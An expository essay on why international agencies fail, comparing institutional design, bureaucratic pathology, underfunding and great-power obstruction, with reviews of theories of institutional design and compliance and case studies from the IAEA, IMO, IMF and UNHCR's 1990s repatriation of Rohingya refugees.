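# Why International Agencies Fail: Institutional Design or Obstruction by Great Powers

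## What counts as failure, and five explanations for it

An international agency is a standing body that governments create to do work that none of them can do well alone. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, tracks epidemics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear fuel does not end up in weapons. An agency has member states, a governing body in which those states make decisions, and a permanent staff called the secretariat. Both the WHO and the IAEA have failed at important moments, and scholars disagree about why. Some blame the agencies' rules, staff or budgets, while others blame powerful member states, which can block, bypass or leave almost any agency. The answer matters to anyone designing a new agency, because better drafting can fix a bad rule but may do little about a powerful state that does not want to be bound.

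### How an agency works

The IAEA is a fairly typical case. Under its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute of 1956, every member has one vote in a General Conference that meets once a year. A Board of Governors with 35 seats does most of the governing between meetings. The outgoing Board reserves some seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and for the most advanced member in any region that has none of the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22. Both bodies decide most questions by simple majority and budgets by a two-thirds majority.

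The Board also appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, to run the secretariat for a four-year term. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. Formal autonomy is the freedom that written rules like these grant an agency, and actual autonomy is the freedom it has in practice. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall expects only a weak link between the two, because no central authority enforces the rules when a state breaks them.

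An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its treaty or governing body gives it. The IAEA's mandate includes promoting peaceful nuclear energy and running safeguards, which are the inspections and accounts that show whether nuclear material has gone to military use. On paper, its inspectors have very wide access to places, data and people, but only for the agency's own projects or for arrangements that the states concerned have asked it to safeguard. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the reports to the Board, which must inform the UN Security Council. The agency can then cut off its help, ask for its materials back and suspend the offender's privileges as a member, but it cannot compel a state to disarm.

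International agencies get part of their money from assessed contributions, the dues that every member owes under an agreed scale. WHO takes its scale from the UN, which bases it mainly on gross domestic product, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. At the IAEA, a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. Agencies also receive voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark, or restrict to a particular purpose. By 2020–21 dues covered only 16% of WHO's budget, as WHO (2025) acknowledged when members voted to raise them. Donors had tightly earmarked 87% of the voluntary money WHO received in 2022–23.

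States that set up an agency can give up control in two separate ways, which Hooghe and Marks (2014) describe in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*. Through delegation, they hand tasks to agents such as the secretariat. Through pooling, they make decisions together and risk losing their national vetoes. A consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no member objects, keeps those vetoes in place. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt shift towards consensus.

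Members can also leave. The IAEA Statute lets them withdraw by written notice. WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) has no clause on withdrawal, so when the US Congress approved membership, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country first paid its dues for the year. The United States has since used that right. An agency's institutional design is made up of all these formal rules, including those on voting, funding, inspection rights and exit.

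### Five kinds of failure

"Failure" covers several different things, and they call for different evidence.

- An agency fails to decide when its members cannot settle on a measure that falls within its mandate. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a draft carbon-pricing scheme in April 2025 and had still not adopted it when talks ended in December 2026, as Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reported.
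- It fails to detect when it misses what its mandate tells it to look for. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.
- It fails to act when it has warning and people in place but does not use them. The UN had peacekeepers in Rwanda in 1994 and did not stop the genocide.
- It fails to change outcomes when it does its job and the problem persists. Gutner and Thompson (2010), in *The politics of IO performance*, mention the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, which may collect catch data and monitor fishing perfectly well while fish stocks run down.
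- It fails to survive when its members abandon it. Governments founded the League of Nations in 1920, bypassed it through the crises of the 1930s and wound it up in 1946.

An institution can fail to survive without formally closing, though. Stephen (2018), in *Will International Institutions Fail Again?*, counts an institution as failing once states stop using it, break its rules or otherwise sideline it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) was partway to failure in this sense when Stephen wrote. Its members make rules by consensus, and the rich countries and the rising powers wanted different rules. When talks deadlocked, the United States and the European Union lost interest and pursued trade agreements outside the WTO.

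Gutner and Thompson place measures of performance on a scale that runs from narrow tasks, such as collecting data, through political effects, such as whether states comply or change their policies, to whether the underlying problem gets better. Good work on small tasks should help with the large ones, but it may not if the agency's methods do not suit the problem or a clash between states cancels the gain. Inferring performance from outcomes is also risky, because an agency with an easy goal can look impressive without doing much. Gutner and Thompson would judge by outcomes mainly where a fairly autonomous agency dominates its field and the solution can be defined and measured, which excludes many agencies.

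Gutner and Thompson also describe an "eye of the beholder" problem, in which the verdict depends on who judges. Whaling and non-whaling members of the International Whaling Commission hold opposite views of how well it works. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, some scholars concluded that the Council was irrelevant and others that it had functioned properly. Agencies' self-evaluations do not solve this, because staff have careers and budgets to protect. A member state may even prefer an agency that performs badly. The IMO's indecision, for example, suits a government that opposes any carbon price on shipping. Gutner and Thompson recommend fixing a baseline before judging, such as the mandate at a given date, and being open about whose objectives are being used. This makes disagreements easier to see but will not end them.

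### Five explanations

Reformers tend to favor the explanation that mandates and rules are weak, because it suggests a remedy. In this view, an agency fails because it lacks the powers to deal with the problem, or because its voting rule lets one member hold up the rest. If so, failures should occur where the agency lacks the necessary powers, whichever state is involved, and the same states should do better once they improve the rules. Iraq seems at first to fit this explanation, because inspectors who go only where a state has declared material are likely to miss what it has not declared.

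Bureaucratic pathology is behaviour that arises from a secretariat's own rules and culture and defeats the agency's purpose. Gutner and Thompson cite Michael Barnett's study of Rwanda, in which UN officials saw a civil war rather than a genocide, partly because a civil war fitted procedures based on impartiality and consent. If this explanation is right, agencies should fail even when members agree and the rules permit action, and their performance should change with their leadership or culture. Lall notes that it also implies that agencies with more freedom from states should perform worse, but disputes that they do.

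If underfunding is to blame, an agency should neglect whatever donors do not pay for and recover when its budget does, with no change in rules or members. The amount of money and its form need separate treatment, because WHO's recent funding became more flexible even as it shrank. Its members agreed in 2022 to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31, and Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* puts them at 40% of the base budget for 2026–27. But WHO had just cut that budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the same dues would be about 32% of the original figure.

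Obstruction is action by a member state that stops an agency from doing what its mandate calls for, whether by voting, applying pressure, withholding money or information, or leaving. Any member can try to obstruct an agency, but great powers can do it more effectively. A great power is a state strong enough to do without the agency or to damage it, and it often has a good outside option, meaning that it can get much of what it wants alone or through another body.

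Lall explains why even states that founded an agency in good faith may come to do this. They start with a common interest and expect to gain from serving it, but unforeseen changes later give each state reasons to put its national interest first. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. If this explanation is right, failures should cluster on questions where a great power has much at stake, while the agency works normally on others. Stephen's account of the Security Council fits this pattern, with deadlock over Syria and Ukraine but continued peacekeeping in African civil conflicts. A related danger is capture, in which a state uses an agency for its own ends without stopping its work. Gutner and Thompson give the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose powerful shareholders have pressed it to lend without strictly enforcing its conditions.

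Finally, the problem may be hard for any agency to solve. An agency with a clear mandate, willing members and efficient procedures can still fail in a country that is unstable, corrupt or unwilling to let it work. If this explanation is right, agencies with different members and rules should fail at the same task, and so should states that attempt it without an agency.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

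Powerful states write the rules and set the budgets, so a great power may be responsible for a weak mandate. The IAEA Statute could not take effect until at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had ratified it. Governments that can keep inspectors' powers narrow at the start have little need to obstruct them later. Gutner and Thompson's table of causes lists incoherent mandates as an external cause, next to power politics among members, but many reformers would call such mandates a design flaw.

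The other explanations overlap in similar ways. Members choose the head of the secretariat, and a timid head may have correctly judged what they will tolerate. Members also decide whether to fund the agency. *The World Trade Organization at Work* (Elsig 2010) describes this overlap at the WTO, whose members act inside the agency when they make its rules and outside it when they carry them out. A study of only the Director-General and staff would miss much of what determines the results.

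The failure to launch the IMO's carbon price fits several of these explanations. It looks like obstruction, because a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the launch in October 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But the members could have put the scheme to a vote in December 2026 and did not. According to Gao, Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended that choice by arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. One could read this as a bad habit of seeking consensus, as excessive caution in the secretariat, or as a realistic view of what a scheme is worth once the United States has rejected it. Some governments also worry about transition costs and the supply of cleaner fuels, which would be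 difficulties under any agency.

### Three comparisons

Comparisons that hold some of these factors fixed can partly separate the five explanations. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Main cause of failure | Same members, different rules | Same rules, different member interests | Same rules and members, different secretariat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak mandate or rules | Better rules bring better results | Little change | Little difference |
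| Bureaucratic pathology | Little change, unless the rules reshape the staff | Little change | Clear difference |
| Underfunding | Improvement only if the new rules bring money | Change only if the budget moves | Little difference if budgets match |
| Obstruction by powerful members | Little change where a great power objects | Results follow the great powers' interests | Little difference |
| Hard problem | Little change | Little change | Little difference |

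Before-and-after studies of rule changes can mislead because rules change only when enough members allow it. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The Conference voted in 1999 to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* lists the change as still not in force because too few members have accepted it. New rules may therefore take effect only after members' interests have changed, and a study may then credit the rules with effects that those interests caused. The most informative cases are those in which a great power disliked the new rule but had to operate under it anyway.

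The IMO offers a small test of how changing interests affect an agency whose rules stay the same. Its members approved the draft scheme in April 2025 but postponed adoption six months later. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) attributes the delay to pressure from the United States. This favours obstruction over weak rules as the explanation, since members had approved the draft under the same rules. The test is imperfect, because approving a draft commits a government to less than adopting it does, and Dominguez also blamed changes of government and unexpected conflicts.

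Two UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, may be the closest match for different secretariats working under similar rules. Lall notes that both have nearly universal membership, a mandate to promote food security, an executive body that seats about a quarter of the members for three-year terms, and around 4,000 staff. Yet in British and Australian government ratings of fifty agencies, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest. Lall uses the pair to support the view that agencies do better when they have more actual autonomy from states. Their rules do differ somewhat, since the World Food Programme relies on voluntary contributions and the Food and Agriculture Organization also collects dues. A gap like this is good evidence of bureaucratic pathology in the lower-rated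 secretariat only if member states interfered with both to about the same degree.

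## Theories of how powerful states shape and override rules

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether an agency's rules have any effect of their own, given that powerful states usually write them. Redesigning the rules matters if they change what states do even somewhat, but not if they only reflect which states were strong when the agency began. Several later theories take intermediate positions and differ mainly over how much constraint a powerful state will accept.

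### Whether rules have effects of their own

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) bases his scepticism about institutions on realism, a school of thought in which states compete for security because no authority stands above them. He assumes that every state has some capacity to hurt the others, none can be certain what the others intend, and each wants above all to survive. States therefore fear each other, rely on themselves and try to become stronger than their rivals. He argues that institutions, which he defines as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, do little to change this.

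Mearsheimer argues that states cooperate, but that two worries hold them back. They fear cheating, which is especially dangerous in military matters because the cheater may gain a decisive advantage. They also worry about relative gains. A state that cares only about absolute gains will sign any deal that leaves it better off, while one that cares about relative gains also considers whether its rival will gain more. The deals that states do strike tend to match the existing balance of power, as Mearsheimer thinks the Cold War arms control treaties did. His main example is NATO, which he says helped prevent a third world war, but as an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet threat. He gives more credit to the balance of power between the two blocs.

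In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why governments would put so much money and reputation into institutions if these made no difference. Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers disliked realism and preferred a more comfortable theory. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with realism's premise that states act rationally. They also pointed out that Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might collapse without a Soviet threat, and that five years later it was taking in new members. Ruggie (1995), in another reply, argued that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims of their own in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them despite realists' objections.

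Keohane and Martin argued that institutions make a difference in conjunction with power, rather than by overriding it, because they supply information, make deals easier to reach and make promises more credible. When several deals are possible and states disagree about which is best, an institution can also make one of them the obvious choice. Keohane and Martin thought relative gains mattered less than Mearsheimer supposed, particularly where more than two states are involved or the joint benefits are large. If states do worry about who gains more, an agency that publishes reliable figures on how the gains are divided may be more useful to them.

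These claims are hard to test because institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. Keohane and Martin's best evidence is Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules about the tanks that ships may use greatly affected how much oil crews deliberately discharged. Keohane and Martin also cite Martin's work on the 1982 Falklands War, when members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina after linking the issue to their budget contributions. Mearsheimer thought this deal had been easy to strike anyway, but Keohane and Martin replied that it had set off public protests in some countries.

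Keohane and Martin are right on the general question, because the rules on oil tanker design alone refute Mearsheimer's claim that institutions have no independent effect. But neither those rules nor the Falklands sanctions required a great power to give up a vital interest. Keohane and Martin therefore do not refute a narrower version of his claim, that rules fail to constrain a great power when its core interests are at stake.

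### Rules chosen to fit the problem

A few years later Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), turned from whether institutions matter to why they differ so much. Institutions vary in how many states they admit, for example, and in whether they give members equal votes or weight votes by size. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states choose these features deliberately to further their own goals. States fight over design because it affects outcomes and design choices are hard to undo. Japan and Germany have modest roles in the UN today because they could not reverse the decision of 1944–45 to leave them off the Security Council.

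The theory links five features of an institution to the problem it has to solve. These are who belongs, which issues it covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls it, and how flexibly it responds to changed circumstances. The problem varies with the number of states involved, the temptation to cheat, disagreement over how to divide the gains, and uncertainty. The theory predicts, for example, that states will write more flexible rules when they are less certain about the future. It also requires rules to be "incentive compatible", meaning that states must have reasons of their own to follow them. An agreement that relies on members to punish cheats will last only if punishing is in those members' interest.

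*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) reports that eight case studies tested these predictions, and that nearly 70% of the findings strongly supported them while about 11% strongly contradicted them. All five studies of the predicted link between uncertainty and flexibility supported it. The least successful prediction was that states would restrict membership when they feared cheating, which all three relevant studies contradicted. Excluding a state does not help when that state is causing the problem. If German factories dump chemicals in the Ruhr and the Dutch suffer downstream, the Dutch need Germany in the agreement. Germany has little reason to join if it is offered only sanctions, so the Dutch may have to pay it to stop the dumping.

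The 70% figure is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because contributors concentrated on the predictions most relevant to their cases and nobody asked them to test the theory against its rivals. Koremenos and colleagues also concluded that power needed to be treated more fully and explicitly. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, argued more bluntly that this line of work left little room for states to disagree about the best design or for the strongest states to get the design they preferred.

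Even so, the theory implies that if the founders wanted a narrow mandate or a slow voting rule, they have good reason to reject an amendment from reformers who assume it was a drafting error.

### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaty promises, and one group of scholars took this as evidence that international rules work without much enforcement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes helped develop this view, which holds that states seldom break rules on purpose. These scholars attribute lapses to vague treaties, limited administrative capacity or economic and social upheaval. They therefore recommend settling disputes, providing help and making behaviour more transparent, and they argue that punishment is costly and usually does not address these causes.

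Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this may show only that governments promised to do little more than they would have done anyway. Governments choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. The paper gives the example of a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, play as few wrong notes as those in a district that made no cuts. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

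Downs and colleagues call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer larger benefits but usually make cheating more tempting. If two countries agree to cut tariffs, each gains most when the other opens its market while it quietly protects its own. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so a heavier punishment is needed to deter cheating.

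The logic can be put in a short formula. Let c be what a state gets in each period while both sides keep the treaty, d what it gets in a period when it cheats, and n what it gets when there is no treaty. Suppose that the other side responds to cheating by suspending the treaty for T periods. The cheat gains d − c once and then loses c − n in each period of punishment. If a benefit one period later is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, cheating does not pay as long as

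d − c ≤ (c − n)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Downs and colleagues consider a case where both countries would charge 100% tariffs without a treaty and the discount factor, δ, is 0.95. If the treaty is suspended for two periods, the country that cheated loses about 1.85 times what the treaty is worth to it per period, which is enough to support a 5% tariff cut. Even if the suspension is endless, it loses only 19 times that per-period value. As the agreed cuts deepen, the gain from cheating eventually exceeds even this loss, so in this example no length of punishment can support a cut deeper than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on assumptions about tariffs, but the existence of an upper limit follows from the general logic.

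The formula also suggests why a great power is hard to bind, although Downs and colleagues do not apply it in this way. A strong outside option raises n. For example, a treaty might be worth 10 per period to each of two states, one of which would get nothing without it and the other 9. Suspending the treaty as punishment would deprive the first state of 10 per period and the second of only 1.

The historical record mostly fits the argument. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it allowed the Soviet Union to finish those under construction. SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s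 required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments deepened. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When they created the WTO, they made approval automatic unless every member opposed it.

The agreements that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it shows a weakness in their argument. Depth depends on what states would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe, so a critic can nearly always argue that a successful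 treaty was shallow.

Applied to agencies, the argument supports Gutner and Thompson's warning about easy goals. An inspection agency may report few violations because its members follow the rules, or because they agreed to very little inspection.

### Informal governance

Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that a state with an attractive alternative to an agency cannot credibly promise to follow rules that would seriously hurt it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states have nowhere better to go, so their promises are credible. The result is usually an unwritten bargain. Weaker members get more formal control than their size would justify, and the agency follows its written rules in ordinary times. In return, they let the leading state take temporary control when its core interests are at stake. Stone calls this informal governance, in which unwritten rules and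 expectations override or replace the formal ones.

Stone distinguishes three kinds of power, and an agency's treaty normally lists only one of them.

- Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and seats on committees.
- Structural power comes from having a good outside option whose use would hurt the other members. A state that exploits it well rarely has to act on it.
- Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of the secretariat or shaping the agenda. Great powers tend to have better information and easier access to key officials, and other states often defer to them on questions that matter less to those states.

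The IMF is Stone's main case. According to Stone's publisher, the United States can control the Fund with only 17% of the votes. Stone attributes this partly to the Fund's design, which combines a weak executive board with a strong management that makes decisions out of public view. Researchers have since used statistics on lending to look for the favours this arrangement would allow, which would count as capture.

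The bargain can fail in two ways. If the leading state intervenes too often, weaker members may decide membership is no longer worthwhile, and the agency loses the legitimacy that made it useful to the leading state. If the members make intervention too difficult, the leading state may act outside the agency. Stone thinks the IMF suffered from the first problem because it favoured American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The Security Council suffered from the second when the United States sidelined it after failing to win its support over the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

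Members can make intervention easier or harder by choosing whom they empower. Courts are relatively well protected because judges have to justify their decisions with legal reasoning and a government that openly pressures them looks bad. An executive with wide discretion is much easier to influence in private. Stone therefore expects more informality where power is very unequal and where the leading state's interests change suddenly, and less where several states could manipulate the agency. For instance, the European Union handles security policy more informally than trade.

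In Stone's account, unlike Lall's, an agency's founders expect their interests to diverge and allow for that in advance. An agency that gives way to a great power in a crisis might therefore be doing what its members expected when they joined, however far it falls short of its written mandate.

Informal practice is not always a sign of great-power control. In a 2013 collection of articles that Stone introduced, Mareike Kleine argued that EU governments depart from their written procedures to help each other through political trouble at home, and disputed that state power explains the pattern. Stone's theory is also difficult to test, because a great power that never intervenes may have no influence or so much that it doesn't need to intervene. The best evidence would be an agency that follows its rules when the leading state cares little about the outcome and departs from them when that state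 cares a great deal.

### Vetoes and exit clauses

Weaker states can also protect themselves through treaty terms. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) studied the founding treaties of organisations created between 1945 and 2005. They found that the more unequal the founders were in power, the more likely they were to include veto rights or exit clauses as safeguards. This is a little surprising if powerful states simply dictate the rules. Daßler and colleagues argue that powerful founders needed the others to join, and had to reassure them that they would not be trapped in an agency run against their interests.

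Vetoes and exit clauses seem to substitute for each other. Daßler and colleagues report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (2025) that 41% of treaties requiring unanimous decisions had exit clauses. The share was 57% for treaties with majority voting and one vote per member, and 77% for those with weighted voting, which usually favours powerful states. When governments negotiated the IMF's founding treaty in 1944, Western powers claimed larger voting shares and gave smaller countries a right to withdraw. An adviser to the US State Department observed at the time that this right would discourage larger countries from using their votes without restraint.

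An earlier working paper by Daßler and colleagues, also called *Insuring the weak*, models how an exit clause can have this effect even if nobody uses it. Suppose a weak state expects to gain 10 from an agency's initial policies, but the dominant members can later vote through changes that move some of that benefit to themselves. If the weak state can leave freely, it will do so if they take more than 10. If it cannot leave, they may take 15, and a government that expects this will refuse to join. In the model, the dominant members restrain themselves and nobody leaves, so a clause that has gone unused for decades may still have restrained them.

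The finding is a correlation, and great powers may want a way out for their own reasons, as the United States did when it joined WHO. The working paper acknowledges that unforeseen events might lead even a dominant state to want an exit clause. Daßler and colleagues report that such clauses do not make withdrawal more likely, but an average across all members could hide a few important exits. They also argue that as Western powers lose control over agencies, they increasingly use vetoes and exit rights, which are safeguards for weak states, to extort concessions or sabotage the agencies' work.

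How a dissatisfied great power responds seems to depend on its alternatives. Heinkelmann-Wild and co-authors examined twelve disputes, including the first Trump administration's conflicts with the World Bank and the WTO. They argue that a state chooses between complaining, subverting the institution, leaving it and trying to roll it back based on how well it can block unwanted decisions from inside and how well it can escape them by going outside. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied exits across 198 states and 534 organisations, and New Books Network's *Exit from International Organizations* summarises their argument that states often leave to negotiate changes, and that leaving damages their reputation and loses them cooperation elsewhere.

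### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers combines these theories. A great power and a group of other states are choosing the rules for a new agency. The table shows what each side would get.

| Arrangement | Great power | Others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great power acts alone | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Binding rules | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rules with an escape clause | 50 | 30 | 80 |
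| Binding rules and a transfer of 25 | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Binding rules produce the largest total benefit, but they give the great power only 30. It can get 45 alone, so it leaves, and the others get 10 instead of 70. An escape clause, which lets the great power ignore the rules when they hurt it most, gives it 50 and the others 30, so everyone accepts. An observer who compared this agency with the binding version would call its rules weak and blame the drafters, although the great power would have left the binding version.

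The drafters can still do better than the escape clause. If the other states accept binding rules and transfer 25 of their 70 to the great power, it gets 55 and they keep 45, compared with 50 and 30 under the escape clause. Any transfer between 20 and 40 would leave both sides better off than the escape clause. The transfer could be money, technology, market access or senior posts. Power limits which designs are feasible, because the great power will refuse anything worth less than 45 to it. Design still matters within that limit. The great power would accept either arrangement, but binding rules with a transfer of 25 are worth 20 more in total than the escape clause, and 15 more to the other states.

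This assumes that the great power cares about its own gains, not its lead over the others. Acting alone gives it a lead of 35, against 20 with the escape clause and 10 with the transfer. A state that cared only about its lead, as Mearsheimer's theory suggests a great power might, would reject both deals. Keeping it in would take a transfer of more than 37.5, which the others could just about accept, because at 37.5 they would have 32.5 left. Concern about relative gains therefore raises the transfer needed here but does not rule out a deal, as long as the other states do not start comparing leads as well.

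The transfer also has to be credible, because the great power will discount the offer if it doubts that the others will pay once it has bound itself. With a transfer of 25, it must be more than 80% sure of getting the money to prefer binding rules to the escape clause. The others risk paying in advance and then seeing the great power leave, which would give it 70 and them −15. Paying in instalments reduces both risks, since the great power can leave if the money stops and the others can stop paying if it leaves. By the logic of Downs and colleagues, a great power that took one instalment and left would gain 15 at once but lose 10 in every later period, so within two periods it would be worse off than if it had stayed.

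Daßler and colleagues suggest giving powerful members special privileges, which would work like the transfer, and penalizing them for leaving. A penalty could only work on a state that had already joined. If it reduced the value of leaving from 45 to below 30, it would keep the great power inside the binding rules without anyone else giving anything up. But a great power that can get 45 by staying out has no reason to sign up for 30 and a penalty.

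## Theories and case studies of failing secretariats

The theories so far explain what an agency does mainly by what its member states want. Other scholars look at the staff, who may have habits and aims that no state gave them. The best-known work of this kind is *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore 1999). Barnett and Finnemore reject the assumption that an agency must be serving its members well because they would otherwise close it. They point out that some agencies repeatedly defeat their own purposes without anyone punishing them, let alone closing them.

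### Where a secretariat gets its authority

Barnett and Finnemore start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that people in modern societies obey officials because officials apply general rules. An official who can say "those are the rules" has some power even without money or soldiers. Officials also know things that politicians do not, so politicians who rely on them end up letting them shape policy as well as carry it out. Both kinds of authority depend on officials looking neutral. UN peacekeeping officials, for example, work hard to show that they are not the tool of any great power.

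A secretariat can use this authority to define a problem for everyone else. The working definition of a refugee at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) affects thousands of people. Barnett and Finnemore add that UNHCR officials came to see refugees as powerless by definition, and so felt no need to consult them about asylum or return. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, because so many people deferred to its experts.

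A realist could reply that these definitions mostly suit strong states, so the staff only borrow those states' power. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this is sometimes true but want researchers to test it instead of assuming it. They cite studies of human rights and weapons taboos in which agencies and campaigners successfully promoted policies that strong states had not at first supported.

### Five sources of pathology

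Barnett and Finnemore call an agency's behaviour dysfunctional when it undermines the agency's stated goals. The cause may be outside the agency, as when states do not want it to do its job, or inside, as when departments fight over budgets. Barnett and Finnemore describe five ways a secretariat's own culture can cause dysfunction, and they use the term "pathologies" only for these.

Rules can become ends in themselves when officials choose goals to suit the procedures they already have. UN missions in countries recovering from war came to treat an election as the sign of success, and they held elections even when officials admitted it was too early. In Bosnia, the voting ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN and outside powers had intervened to prevent.

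Officials also apply universal rules to cases that differ. During the Asian financial crises of the late 1990s, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America. But the Asian governments had not been overspending, and the IMF later admitted that its advice had made matters worse. The UN envoy Yasushi Akashi had some success in Cambodia by avoiding force and staying neutral. Critics say he then took the same approach to Bosnia and did not use force to defend the "safe havens" when force would probably have worked.

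Small departures from the rules can become normal, an idea Barnett and Finnemore take from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. An organisation bends a rule once, after careful thought, and nothing goes wrong. It bends the rule again, and after enough staff have left, nobody remembers that the practice ever seemed risky. Barnett and Finnemore's example is UNHCR, which gradually lowered its standards for sending refugees home, but they knew of no study that had examined this process in an international agency.

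Secretariats are more likely to be insulated from the results of their work when success is hard to measure and when most of the staff share the same professional training. Economists ran the World Bank for much of its history. The anthropologist James Ferguson found that the Bank's report on Lesotho described a country that historians and geographers would hardly have recognised, with the kind of problems the Bank knew how to solve. He traced a record of failed projects to this view of the country.

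Finally, parts of a secretariat may develop conflicting cultures. In Bosnia, some UN staff put delivering aid and protecting civilians first, while others thought the UN's authority depended on not taking sides. The UN ended up with contradictory policies and did neither job well.

The preferences of member states could plausibly explain many of these examples too. Governments that pay for a peacekeeping mission may want an early election because it gives them a date to leave. In Bosnia, the Security Council had authorised "all necessary means", but its members had their own doubts about using force. Barnett and Finnemore acknowledge that demands from states can override a secretariat's culture, and that conflicting demands can create the muddled missions that encourage pathologies. They expect the first three pathologies to some degree in any bureaucracy, and more of all five where the mission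 is vague, feedback is weak and professional training is strong.

### The return of the Rohingya

*Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) applies the theory to three cases: the IMF's expansion into national economic policy, the UN Secretariat's failure to recommend intervention early in the Rwandan genocide, and UNHCR's approach to sending refugees home. The return of Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma (now Myanmar) in the 1990s is a good test of the theory because both UNHCR staff and the states involved had reasons to want it.

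The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. About 250,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 1991–92 and reported forced labour, rape, torture and killings, according to Dock (2020), who studied the episode in UNHCR's archives. UNHCR's governing body had declared in 1985 that refugees should go home only at their "freely expressed wish" and in conditions of absolute safety. International law also forbids *refoulement*, the return of refugees to places where their life or freedom would be in danger.

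UNHCR at first interviewed Rohingya refugees individually and held information sessions. In July 1994 it announced that it would replace these with mass registration and sessions promoting return, according to *Ten Years for the Rohingya Refugees* (2018) by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that worked in the camps. A month later UNHCR stated that 95% of the 176,000 refugees it had registered had chosen to go back. But when MSF surveyed refugees in March 1995, 63% did not want to return and 65% did not know that they could refuse. In one camp in February 1995, only 16% knew that they could refuse, according to a timeline in MSF (2019).

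The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because refugees who wanted to go home may already have left by March 1995. Their departure could account for some of the reluctance MSF found, but not for how few people knew their rights. According to MSF (2026), it asked UNHCR in May 1995 to stop its repatriation work until refugees had all the available information about conditions in Myanmar. UNHCR's own later historical review lists the Rohingya return among those that at times compromised the principle of voluntary repatriation.

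In *UNHCR and the ethics of repatriation*, published in Forced Migration Review, Barnett draws on interviews with UNHCR officials in Geneva to argue that the agency developed a "repatriation culture" from the 1980s. Lawyers in its Protection Division saw themselves as the refugees' advocates, while staff in the regional offices were more willing to work with governments. After a reorganisation, the regional offices no longer reported to the Protection Division, and their view prevailed. UNHCR also began to use the term "voluntariness", under which a refugee's consent was no longer required if conditions at home had improved or seemed likely to. One official told Barnett that the agency's limit was that it would never physically force anyone to return.

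Staff who took this view reasonably argued that refugees might be safer at home than in a hostile camp, and that an agency that waited for ideal conditions could wait forever. If Bangladesh was going to send people back anyway, UNHCR could at least be there to help them. In February 1994 it had established a small presence in the area the refugees had fled, and by the end of that year it had access to all of it.

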